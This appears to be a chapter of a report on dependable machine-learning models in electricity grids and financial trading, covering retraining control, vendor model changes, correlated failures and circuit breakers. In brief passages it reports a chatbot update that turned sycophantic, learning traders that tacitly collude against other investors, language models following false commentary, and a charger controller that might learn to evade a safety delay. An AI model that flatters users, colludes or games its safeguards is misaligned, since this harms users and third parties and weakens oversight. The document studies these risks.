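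The crew passes if it notices the problem without a hint, adopts the fallback by 11:30 and schedules enough generation for 33 gigawatts. It must do this without phoning the person who wrote the fallback rule. The modelling team passes separately if it finds the cause by 14:00. A team that fails repeats the drill within a month, after the operator has fixed whatever went wrong.

A crew that distrusts every forecast would pass this test too easily. On some drill days, the forecast should therefore be surprising but correct, such as a record peak on a very cold day. A crew that rejects a correct forecast without good reason fails.

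If five crews each do the drill twice a year and pass all ten times, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still 26 percent. The drills are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that crews are ready. At least one drill a year should use the holiday rota, because Citigroup's mistaken order came on a public holiday, when the team that usually watched for such alerts was on leave.

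## Retraining, updates and bought-in models

Operators retrain their forecasting models to stop them going out of date. Retraining changes the parameters, so it produces a new model. If the model in the control room has been retrained since last year's tests and drills, those results describe the previous model.

After retraining, the hazard analysis, the reserves and the fallback still count as evidence because they don't depend on the model's parameters, but the record of errors applies only to the old version. If the grid operator retrains every month and sees no large error in three years, it has tested 36 models for a month each. It can still argue that its retraining method produces good models. However, with no bad versions among 36, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of bad versions is 8 percent, or nearly one a year. This bound also assumes that a month is long enough to expose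 a bad version, which isn't true of a version that fails only in heatwaves.

### When a change needs a test

RTS 6 requires an investment firm to retest its algorithms after a material change. ESMA (2026) interprets a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It advises firms, as good practice, to consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed, changing an alert threshold or trading in a new market.

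Taken literally, ESMA's definition covers every refit, because refitting is meant to change a model's behaviour. A broker that refits its execution model every weekend would have to repeat its full tests each time. The word "consider" seems to allow some judgement, but ESMA doesn't say how large a change has to be, so the broker must choose a threshold. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can then add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

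Suppose the broker runs the full tests only if a refit changes the model's average slice by more than 5 percent, and each weekly refit makes the slices 2 percent larger (assumed figures). After 26 weeks the slices are about 1.67 times their original size (1.02²⁶), and no refit has triggered the full tests.

| Refit | Change from last week's version | Change from the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|
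| 1 | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| 13 | 2 percent | 29 percent |
| 26 | 2 percent | 67 percent |

A broker that looks only at the middle column never runs the tests. It can fix this by also comparing each version with the last fully tested one, which triggers a test at the third refit. Changes can accumulate even if they don't all go in the same direction. If each refit is equally likely to make the slices 2 percent larger or smaller, the typical change after 26 weeks is still about 2 × √26, or 10 percent.

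Comparing the new version with last week's is still useful for catching sudden faults. Suppose the slices have grown by 4 percent since the last full test, and a damaged data file then shrinks them by 4 percent in one weekend. The new version would look almost identical to the tested one, but comparing it with last week's would reveal the sudden drop.

Both comparisons should use the models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs, because two neural networks can have very different parameters and behave almost identically. The broker should check the largest differences as well as the average, since a refit that changes the average slice by 1 percent may double slices in a turbulent market. Only the full tests should reset the baseline. If a quick check also resets it, changes can accumulate unseen again.

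### A release procedure

The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is voluntary and deals mainly with security. According to the law firm Ashurst, it urges developers to treat major updates as new versions and to test them before they go live. The same principle works for dependability. For each new version, the operator:

1. runs it and the current version on a fixed test set;
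2. compares the two on past crises;
3. runs it in parallel with the current version;
4. gives it limited authority at first;
5. stores the previous version and tests the way back to it.

Running both versions on the same days makes the first step much more sensitive. Suppose each version's daily error has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.95 because the same unusual days cause errors in both. The difference then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × 0.05), or 0.47 points. Detecting that the new version is worse by 0.1 points takes about 140 test days, whereas comparing its error with a known long-term average would take about 1,400.

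A fixed test set becomes less reliable if the modellers keep using it to choose the best candidate model, just as past market data does when reused in backtests. The people who approve releases should therefore hold a second set that the modellers never see, and replace part of it every year.

The second step guards against forgetting. A forecaster that always trains on the latest three years will eventually lose the last severe winter from its data, and its average error may improve in the same month. If the average error falls from 2.0 to 1.9 percent while the error on the ten worst past days rises from 4 to 7 percent, the operator should reject the new version. If a past crisis is still in the training data, testing the model on that crisis is not a fair test, because the model was trained on the answers. The modellers can instead train a second copy by the same method without the crisis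 data, and test that copy.

The length of the parallel run should depend on the change. For a routine refit, two weeks may be enough to show that data arrive on time and the outputs look normal. A forecaster with a new structure or new inputs should run in parallel through every season. In its first weeks of real use, the broker's new version should take only new client orders, while the old one finishes the orders it has started. Otherwise the two versions may record different numbers of shares still to be bought.

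Rolling back to an earlier model often fails because the data or systems around it have changed. If the weather supplier has switched to a new file format, last month's forecasting model may be unable to read today's data. At Knight Capital, going back to the old code made the losses worse. The operator should therefore rehearse the rollback with current data at each release and time how long it takes.

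Sometimes there is no time for the whole procedure, as in the first week of a lockdown. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need can force a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In such cases, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. For the grid operator, this could mean holding extra reserve until the tests are complete.

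### Scheduled, triggered or continuous retraining

| Approach | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled, for example monthly | Slow change; testers who need to plan their work | A sudden change waits about two weeks on average for the next refit, and then for the tests |
| Triggered by a monitor | Rare, abrupt change | Little new data to learn from; the alarm may come from a fault in the inputs |
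| Continuous | Daily change with outcomes that arrive quickly | Nobody has tested the version in use; bad data take effect at once |

When an alarm goes off, the operator should investigate, and switch to the fallback if necessary, before retraining, because the alarm doesn't show why the model is wrong. Triggered retraining seems the most efficient approach, since the operator retrains only when the model needs it, but it can build a data fault into the model. Suppose the weather supplier's feed repeats the same old temperatures every morning, which sets off an alarm and an automatic refit. The new version learns from these records that demand hardly responds to temperature, so its forecasts are still bad after the supplier repairs the feed.

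Continuous retraining leaves no time for the release procedure before each update. The operator can instead test the updating rule by running it on data from past years, with a stuck sensor or sudden factory closures added. The operator can also cap how far the daily updates move the forecast from that of the last tested version, for instance at 3 percent. In the French lockdown of 2020, such a cap would probably have limited a useful correction, so an engineer needs the authority to raise it.

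A full refit every few months, with a small, capped daily correction, looks like the best compromise for the forecaster. The operator should avoid releasing a new version just before a heatwave or a holiday, when a mistake would do the most harm and fewer people are there to notice it. The broker learns the cost of its orders within hours, so it can refit more often, as long as it still compares the model with the last tested version.

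### Changes that nobody approved

A release procedure gives little protection if people can alter the model afterwards. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to choose trades for its clients. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that many employees had unrestricted access to a database that stored the parameters of some trading models. Staff had reported the problem, and the SEC said the firm took four years to address it.

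Two Sigma told investors in October 2023 that an employee's changes to its models had cost clients some $170 million. Other clients' funds made more than $400 million more than they otherwise would have. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, in a settlement that also covered a breach of whistleblower rules. The gains don't cancel the losses, because they went to different clients and none of these clients had agreed to the risk.

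The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to Mint, prosecutors say he changed the parameters after the firm had approved the models, to make them seem more successful and raise his pay, which reached $23 million for 2022. He was a fugitive when the indictment became public in September 2025. In a 2023 court filing, he denied responsibility for the losses, blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If they did, the firm may have been running other models that differed from the approved versions.

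Conventional change control can miss this kind of alteration because it concentrates on code. The parameters of a statistical or learned model determine much of its behaviour, but they may be stored in a database as ordinary data. A firm can therefore require two reviewers for every line of code and still let one researcher edit a coefficient alone.

A partial remedy is a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the parameter file. If any number in the file changes, so does the fingerprint. The approver stores the fingerprint of the tested version where the modellers cannot edit it, and the trading system does not start if the two don't match. The check would also reveal a server that still has an old version. It cannot show that the approved model was any good, so the approver should be somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the model's results. The parameters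 of a continuously updated model are meant to change, so the firm has to fingerprint the updating program and its caps instead.

### What the buyer of a model needs

A firm that buys its model has less control over changes but the same legal responsibility. ESMA expects an investment firm to understand and oversee the design, testing and operation of a bought-in algorithm, and to have access to its data, test documents and records. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. ESMA wants the firm to help set the pre-trade controls, since the supplier doesn't know how much loss the firm can bear.

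Grid operators may acquire a machine-learning component without setting out to buy one. CISA reports that some operational devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to negotiate contracts that disclose these features and where the models run. It also says suppliers should tell customers when they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It suggests asking whether the product can run on the operator's own premises, and says the operator should control when AI features are on or off.

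| The buyer must be able to | What the supplier should provide | What the buyer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| See | Period and type of training data, known weaknesses, notice of every change | Log all inputs and outputs |
| Test | Access to each new version before its release | Keep test days that the supplier never receives |
| Switch off | A documented way to disable the model | Block its outputs and use the fallback |

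Suppliers often refuse to reveal how their models work. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a bought-in model, but still considers it sound practice to validate the model and monitor its results. For a neural network, knowing what the training data cover may be more useful than having the code, because a reviewer can't predict the network's behaviour by reading its code. A grid operator that can't find out whether the training data include a severe winter should treat severe cold as outside the model's operating range until its own tests show otherwise.

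A small utility may lack the bargaining power to obtain any of this. It can still do everything in the last column and use the model only where a mistake would do little harm.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Many suppliers run the model on their own computers, and customers send data and receive answers over the internet. The supplier can then replace the model for every customer overnight. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and users found that it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later. It later said that its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A supplier's tests can therefore miss a change that matters to its customers, and in this case the customers could not choose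 when the old version came back.

A customer can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version if the supplier offers one. It should also check for changes by sending the same 50 inputs every morning and comparing the answers with the stored ones. For a forecasting model that always gives the same output for the same input, any difference means something has changed. Language models are harder to check because, as CISA notes, their engineers usually build in some randomness. If a model's accuracy on a question falls from 95 percent to 85 percent, the customer needs about 44 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

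Withdrawal is harder to deal with, because a fixed version helps only as long as the supplier keeps running it. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its programming interface on 14 July. The model had been available only since February, though the word "Preview" in its name was a sign that it might not last. Three months may be enough to replace the model in a program that summarises documents. But a grid operator that needs to run a new forecasting model alongside the old one for a year, to test it in every season, would have to rely for the other nine months on its fallback or on a replacement it had hardly tested. The supplier's other customers would be looking for replacements at the same time.

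The contract should therefore require the supplier to give at least as much notice as the operator needs to replace the model, or let the operator keep running a copy. A frozen copy will slowly go out of date, but the operator can monitor this and prepare. If the supplier refuses both, the operator should run its old forecasting method every day beside the hosted model, and add the cost of doing so to the hosted model's price when comparing it with a model it can keep.

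## When many systems react together

When a supplier withdraws a hosted model, its customers all have to replace it in the same few months. On a stock exchange, many firms may have to react to the same event within seconds. Suppose ten firms use machine-learning models to trade a share, each set to stop sending orders when prices swing more widely than in its test data. If prices swing that widely one afternoon, all ten models stop as designed, and a pension fund that needs to sell finds hardly any buyers. Its sales push the price down further, which keeps the models switched off.

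All ten firms followed good practice, but each had tested its model in a market where the other nine were still trading. Separate systems can act at the same time because they share several things.

| What the systems share | In a market | On a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A news feed wrongly reports a bankruptcy, and every model sells | One weather service misses a cold front, and every region's forecast is too low |
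| Supplier | A faulty update stops several brokers' software | A faulty update stops every car charger of one brand |
| Objective | Every model tries to finish buying before the close | Every battery charges in the cheapest hour |
| Safety rule | Every model stops at the same price swing | All the equipment disconnects at the same voltage |

This is common-cause failure again, but the parts now belong to different organisations, and nobody draws a fault tree for all of them together.

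### The odds of leaving together

Suppose each of the ten firms is absent from the market in 1 percent of hours (all figures here are assumed). If the absences are independent, the chance that five or more firms are absent in the same hour is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of ten. This comes to about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose that half of each firm's absences come from one trigger that affects all ten. The trigger occurs in 0.5 percent of hours, so all ten firms are absent together in about 1 hour in 200.

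| Share of absences with a shared trigger | Five or more firms absent | In a market open 2,142 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour in 41 million | Once in 19,000 years |
| 1 percent | 1 hour in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| 10 percent | 1 hour in 1,000 | Twice a year |
| 50 percent | 1 hour in 200 | 11 times a year |

Each firm is absent 1 percent of the time in every row, so its own records cannot tell it which row it is in.

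Many firms can stop trading at once even when the trigger doesn't affect all of them. If the trigger occurs twice as often, but each firm reacts to it only half the time, five or more firms are absent together in about 1 of every 160 hours. Differences between firms help only if they keep most firms trading.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of this kind involved conventional software rather than modern machine learning. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the official account in September 2010.

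Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used an execution program, a rule-based counterpart of the broker's model, that was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

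This rule is weak because high volume doesn't mean there are many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every resale counted as volume. For example, if traders pass 9,000 contracts around three times, they add 27,000 to the volume, and the program sells another 2,430.

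The E-Mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved beyond set limits, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. Some firms then stopped trading altogether. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes, such as one cent, that nobody had expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' values a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m.

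### Who caused it?

The exchange that lists the E-Mini objected to the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 percent of the day's volume. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined records of individual transactions and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. It is therefore hard to blame the crash on a sudden change in these traders' behaviour, although a pattern that is harmless on an ordinary day may do harm under heavy selling.

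In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the official explanation that a large sale was carried out badly in a nervous market.

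Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting in unison. This describes the second stage well, when many firms' systems paused together, but fits the first less well because that stage began with a single program whose rule reacted to other traders' volume.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Learned models could also move together because it is profitable, rather than by accident. Suppose two traders both know what an asset is worth. Each can earn more by trading more, but large orders move the price towards that value and reduce the profit on every unit for both. If both trade less, both earn more, at the expense of the people they trade with.

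Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give the best order sizes in a standard model of such a market. The resulting profits, with 100 as the competitive level, are:

| | Other trader competes | Other trader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You compete as well as you can | 100 | 127 |
| You hold back | 84 at worst | 112.5 |

A trader whose rival holds back gains by breaking ranks, so rational traders need a threat of punishment to keep them in line.

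In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs would learn by themselves to trade less aggressively. Two programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, usually takes the best one and sometimes tries another at random. The programs chose from 15 order sizes and knew the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. They could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of market conditions.

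When random trading by others was light, the two programs earned about 10 percent more than they would have by competing. A large unexpected price movement led both to trade aggressively for about two periods, as if to punish each other for cheating, and this cut their profits. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

The programs also earned extra profits when random trading was heavy, but they did so without reacting to price movements. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning, which they call "artificial stupidity". Large orders have more variable results than small ones. After one bad loss, a program rates a large order as very poor and seldom tries it again, so it never learns that the order is good on average. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which happens to be profitable for both.

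The researchers present the study as a proof of concept, and its setup differs greatly from a real exchange. Both traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. Learning took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during market hours, that would take about two and a half to 6,500 years. A firm could train much faster in a simulator, but it would need realistic simulated rivals.

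Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" where there is no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is partly about words, but it raises the useful question of whether a trader that deviated would face any consequences. Tran and Yu tested this by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to deviate for one period, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the copy with that in the original.

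Their Q-learning traders closed 86 percent of the gap between competition and a perfect cartel. However, when one trader deviated, its rival never reacted, and the deviation was profitable. A version that ignored future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. Both results point to the learning bias. In a different game, where firms set prices for customers, Q-learning programs did punish, responding to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished.

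The remedy depends on the cause. Tran and Yu removed the bias in trading by changing how the programs learned from actions they had not taken. That change would not help with programs that really punish each other. For those, a regulator might instead limit what the programs can observe about their rivals.

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) comes closest to the broker's case because it examines two learned agents that execute large orders in the same share. They also did better than competition would allow, but the study does not call this tacit collusion. According to the study, prices may reflect information more slowly, which harms other investors. More traders may reduce the problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites research on pricing in which collusion disappeared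 in markets with up to ten firms.

### A run on a simulated fund

Holding back costs other investors a little on each trade. A rush to sell can bring down a fund. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could take their money out early. An investor who leaves receives 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each departure harms those who stay. An investor who stays receives

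(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where W is the number who leave and θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1.0 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It is sensible to stay if one expects the others to stay, and sensible to leave if one expects most of them to leave.

In all 25 training runs of 500,000 rounds each, the Q-learning investors ended up acting together. They all left the fund when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. In a risky version, the fund paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of departures. The average payoff was the same, but the investors left even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

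The learning rule explains why. After each round in which an investor stays,

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five failures in a row reduce an investor's estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the guaranteed 1 from leaving. The chance of such a run is 1 in 3,125, but over so many rounds it will happen. The investor then stays only in occasional random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on, and so has little chance to correct the estimate. As others leave for the same reason, staying becomes less attractive for everyone.

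The researchers also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of the language model DeepSeek R1, all with the same instructions. The copies compared average payoffs correctly, and risk made almost no difference to their choices. They made the same choice when the fund was very weak or very strong. In between, their predictions of what the others would do differed, so some left and some stayed. When each copy received a slightly different private estimate of θ, their reasoning was similar and so were their cut-offs.

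The programs that coordinated best therefore produced the worst runs. The paper tested one model in three trials of a simple game, so it doesn't show that language models are safer in general. The game's instructions also stated the payoffs, which real investors rarely know.

### Better traders with shared mistakes

Studies from 2025 put language models into more realistic markets. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated exchange with a persistent list of buy and sell orders and gave the models different trading strategies. The models followed their strategies consistently, which suggests that variety in such a market depends a good deal on what firms tell their models to do. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do, and did not produce the large price bubbles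 seen in experiments with people.

Ross and colleagues looked for what such models have in common. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value explained. The remaining parts were correlated. If each trader's remaining part has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average over N traders has variance

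(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for the variance of the average, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Ten such traders would reduce the variance to 0.011, and a thousand would reduce it only to 0.010. Ten independent models would reduce it to 0.002.

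The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs.

In a second experiment, the models traded alongside random traders in a market where the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, moved the price in the right direction in only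 42 percent of its trades.

The test was severe, because the commentary told the models to trade on the lower estimate and was more unanimous than any real news feed. The result therefore reflects obedience to bad instructions as well as poor judgement. Each simulated market also contained only one kind of language model, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped.

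### More liquidity or more herding?

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his co-authors have made the best-known case that AI threatens financial stability. Anand and colleagues summarize that case as arguing that AI can amplify booms and busts, fail in situations nobody foresaw, and learn to exploit the financial system's rules. In later work, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that fast systems that share data sources can make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Speed matters because other buyers need time to arrive. They can replace ten firms that leave the market over a week, but not ten that leave within a second.

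The opposing argument is that better-informed traders correct wrong prices. When a share's price falls below its value, a good model buys, which supports the price and gives sellers someone to trade with. The experiments with accurate information support this argument. Models with different strategies and time horizons should also help, because one may be buying when another is selling.

Both arguments can be true of the same market. Better models reduce the average error, but the errors that remain are more likely to be shared. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, provided their mistakes are independent. A regulator who measures pricing errors in a calm year may therefore see steady improvement while missing the growing risk of shared errors.

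The benefits seem likely on most days, but they don't cancel the danger on the worst days. As far as anyone can tell, neither the benefits nor the danger is large yet. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, although this could change quickly.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Systems with identical settings have already reacted together on an electricity network, again without machine learning. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, an area with many data centres, caused six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line. NERC's review, published in January 2025, found that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected itself.

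A data centre has batteries that take over during a voltage drop, and it normally returns to the grid moments later. But at many centres, three disturbances within a minute made the equipment switch to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnected it by hand. This is a reasonable way to protect one building, but when many centres did it at once, the grid suddenly had 1,500 megawatts too much generation. Its frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

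The frequency rose only slightly, from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and nobody lost power. A much larger loss of load could have caused power stations to disconnect too. If the centres' limits had been spread evenly between three and ten disturbances, about half of the load would have stayed connected through all six. But no single data centre has much reason to choose a higher limit, so the grid operator has to coordinate or require the settings.

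### Controllers that follow the same signal

Learned controllers can create the same problem when they all respond to the same price. If the chargers for 200,000 electric cars each draw 7 kilowatts and have all learned to start at midnight, when electricity gets cheaper, demand will jump by 1,400 megawatts at that moment. A forecasting model trained on records from before the cars arrived would miss the jump, and so would any test with only one charger.

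Ramchurn, Vytelingum and colleagues (2011), in *Agent-Based Control for Decentralised Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, simulated software agents that choose when to run household appliances. They warn that uncoordinated agents can come to behave so similarly that they create new peaks in demand. To prevent this, they had the agents adapt gradually to prices instead of all moving to the cheapest hour at once. In a simulation based on average consumption in 26 million British homes, this reduced peak household demand by up to 17 percent. The agents were much simpler than current learned controllers, and average profiles leave out much of the variety between real homes, so the result is better evidence that the method can reduce peaks than of how large the reduction would be.

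Great Britain has a simpler safeguard. Since 2022, new home chargers have had to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a change such as a cheaper rate. For the 200,000 cars, this slows the jump to 140 megawatts a minute. The delay should be outside the learned part of the charger, because a controller rewarded for low bills might otherwise learn to avoid it.

Frequency is an even faster common signal. When generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops everywhere on the grid, and batteries can respond within a second. Suppose each controller corrects a share g of any imbalance that it measures, and n controllers act on the same reading. Then

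next imbalance = current imbalance × (1 − n × g)

A controller that trained alone might learn to correct 60 percent of a power shortage at each step, which reduces a shortage of 100 megawatts to 40 and then 16. Ten copies of it would together correct 600 percent and turn the shortage into a surplus of 500 megawatts. At the next step they would turn that into a shortage of 2,500 megawatts, if they had enough power. The swings die out only if the number of controllers multiplied by the fraction each one corrects is below 2. Engineers avoid this problem with conventional controllers by assigning each unit a share of the response.

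In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang build the safeguard into the learned controller by restricting the neural network's structure so that the grid remains stable whatever parameter values training produces. In their simulations, these controllers also outperformed the best conventional controllers of a simple type. They prove stability only for a simplified grid, so an operator should still test many copies of the controller together, with delayed measurements.

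### Halts and the rush before them

The oldest remedy for markets is to stop trading for a while. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return, which is good evidence that even a very short halt can help. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close until the next day. The index reached the first limit on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

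China had a very different experience in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening and the second almost immediately after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days in use.

The prospect of a trading halt can make people sell sooner, because they know that they may soon be unable to. If trading halts after a 5 percent fall and the market is already down 4.5 percent, they sell now and help to push it to 5. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a halt can make prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it. The narrow gap between China's two limits probably made matters worse,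 since anyone who had not sold before the first halt could do so only until the market fell another two percentage points.

A trading model could learn to exploit this advantage even if no one programs the rule into it. If selling before past halts was profitable, training will reward it. Firms should therefore include halts in their simulations and check whether the model sells faster as prices approach the limit.

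### A kill switch for the whole market

Breeden has suggested that authorities consider whether markets need further safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question to explore through simulations, and the Bank of England has not proposed a rule.

A switch that stopped all trading would work much like existing halts. A switch that stopped only AI models would let people and conventional programs keep trading, but its operator would have to know which orders came from AI. European exchanges must already be able to identify orders from algorithms, though these include rule-based programs as well as AI.

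Switching off every AI model would also cause the mass withdrawal the authorities want to prevent. Suppose the models supply 60 percent of the orders waiting on the exchange, and a sale moves the price in inverse proportion to the number of waiting orders. Without the models, the same sale would move the price two and a half times as far. Switching them off makes sense if they are selling wildly, but not if most of them are still buying after others have stopped. It would be safer to first limit how fast the models can sell, and to stop them completely only when all other traders are stopped too.

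### Joint tests and different suppliers

Joint stress tests can reveal a shared reaction before it does harm. The Bank of England has run exercises in which firms say how they would respond to a crisis, learn how the others would respond, and then respond again. A firm that says in the first round that it would sell bonds may find in the second that all the others would sell them too.

The Bank is now extending this to AI. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding that could amplify sales in a crisis. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is also working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), which uses language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS says the project's aims include finding out what makes the models act alike and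 which interventions change their behaviour. The project is still under way, and general-purpose models in a simulator may not behave like the systems that firms build from them.

Supervisors could apply Ross and colleagues' method to real trading systems. They could send the same scenarios to every large trading firm, collect each model's decisions and measure how closely they agree. Firms would not have to reveal how their models work. With 64 scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is enough to distinguish firms whose models make similar decisions from the rest. The scenarios should include false news and missing data, since agreement on accurate information may be harmless.

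Using different suppliers protects best against outages and bad updates. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and customers with other security software were unaffected. Using different suppliers may do much less to stop systems from making the same bad decision, because Ross and colleagues found models from different companies no less alike than models from the same one. Brokers that buy different models but subscribe to the same news feed can still all sell on the same false report. Different data sources, time horizons and stopping limits probably help more here than different suppliers.

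A single firm can't see how concentrated the market is, because it doesn't know what its competitors use. In the UK, the Treasury can designate important suppliers as "critical third parties", which brings their services to the financial system under the regulators' oversight. Bruce reports that the Treasury had not yet used this power in April 2026, when a minister expected the first decisions by the end of the year. Designation would give regulators a better view of the largest AI and cloud companies, but not of smaller shared dependencies such as a specialist data feed. Regulators should therefore also ask trading firms to list the data and models they rely on.
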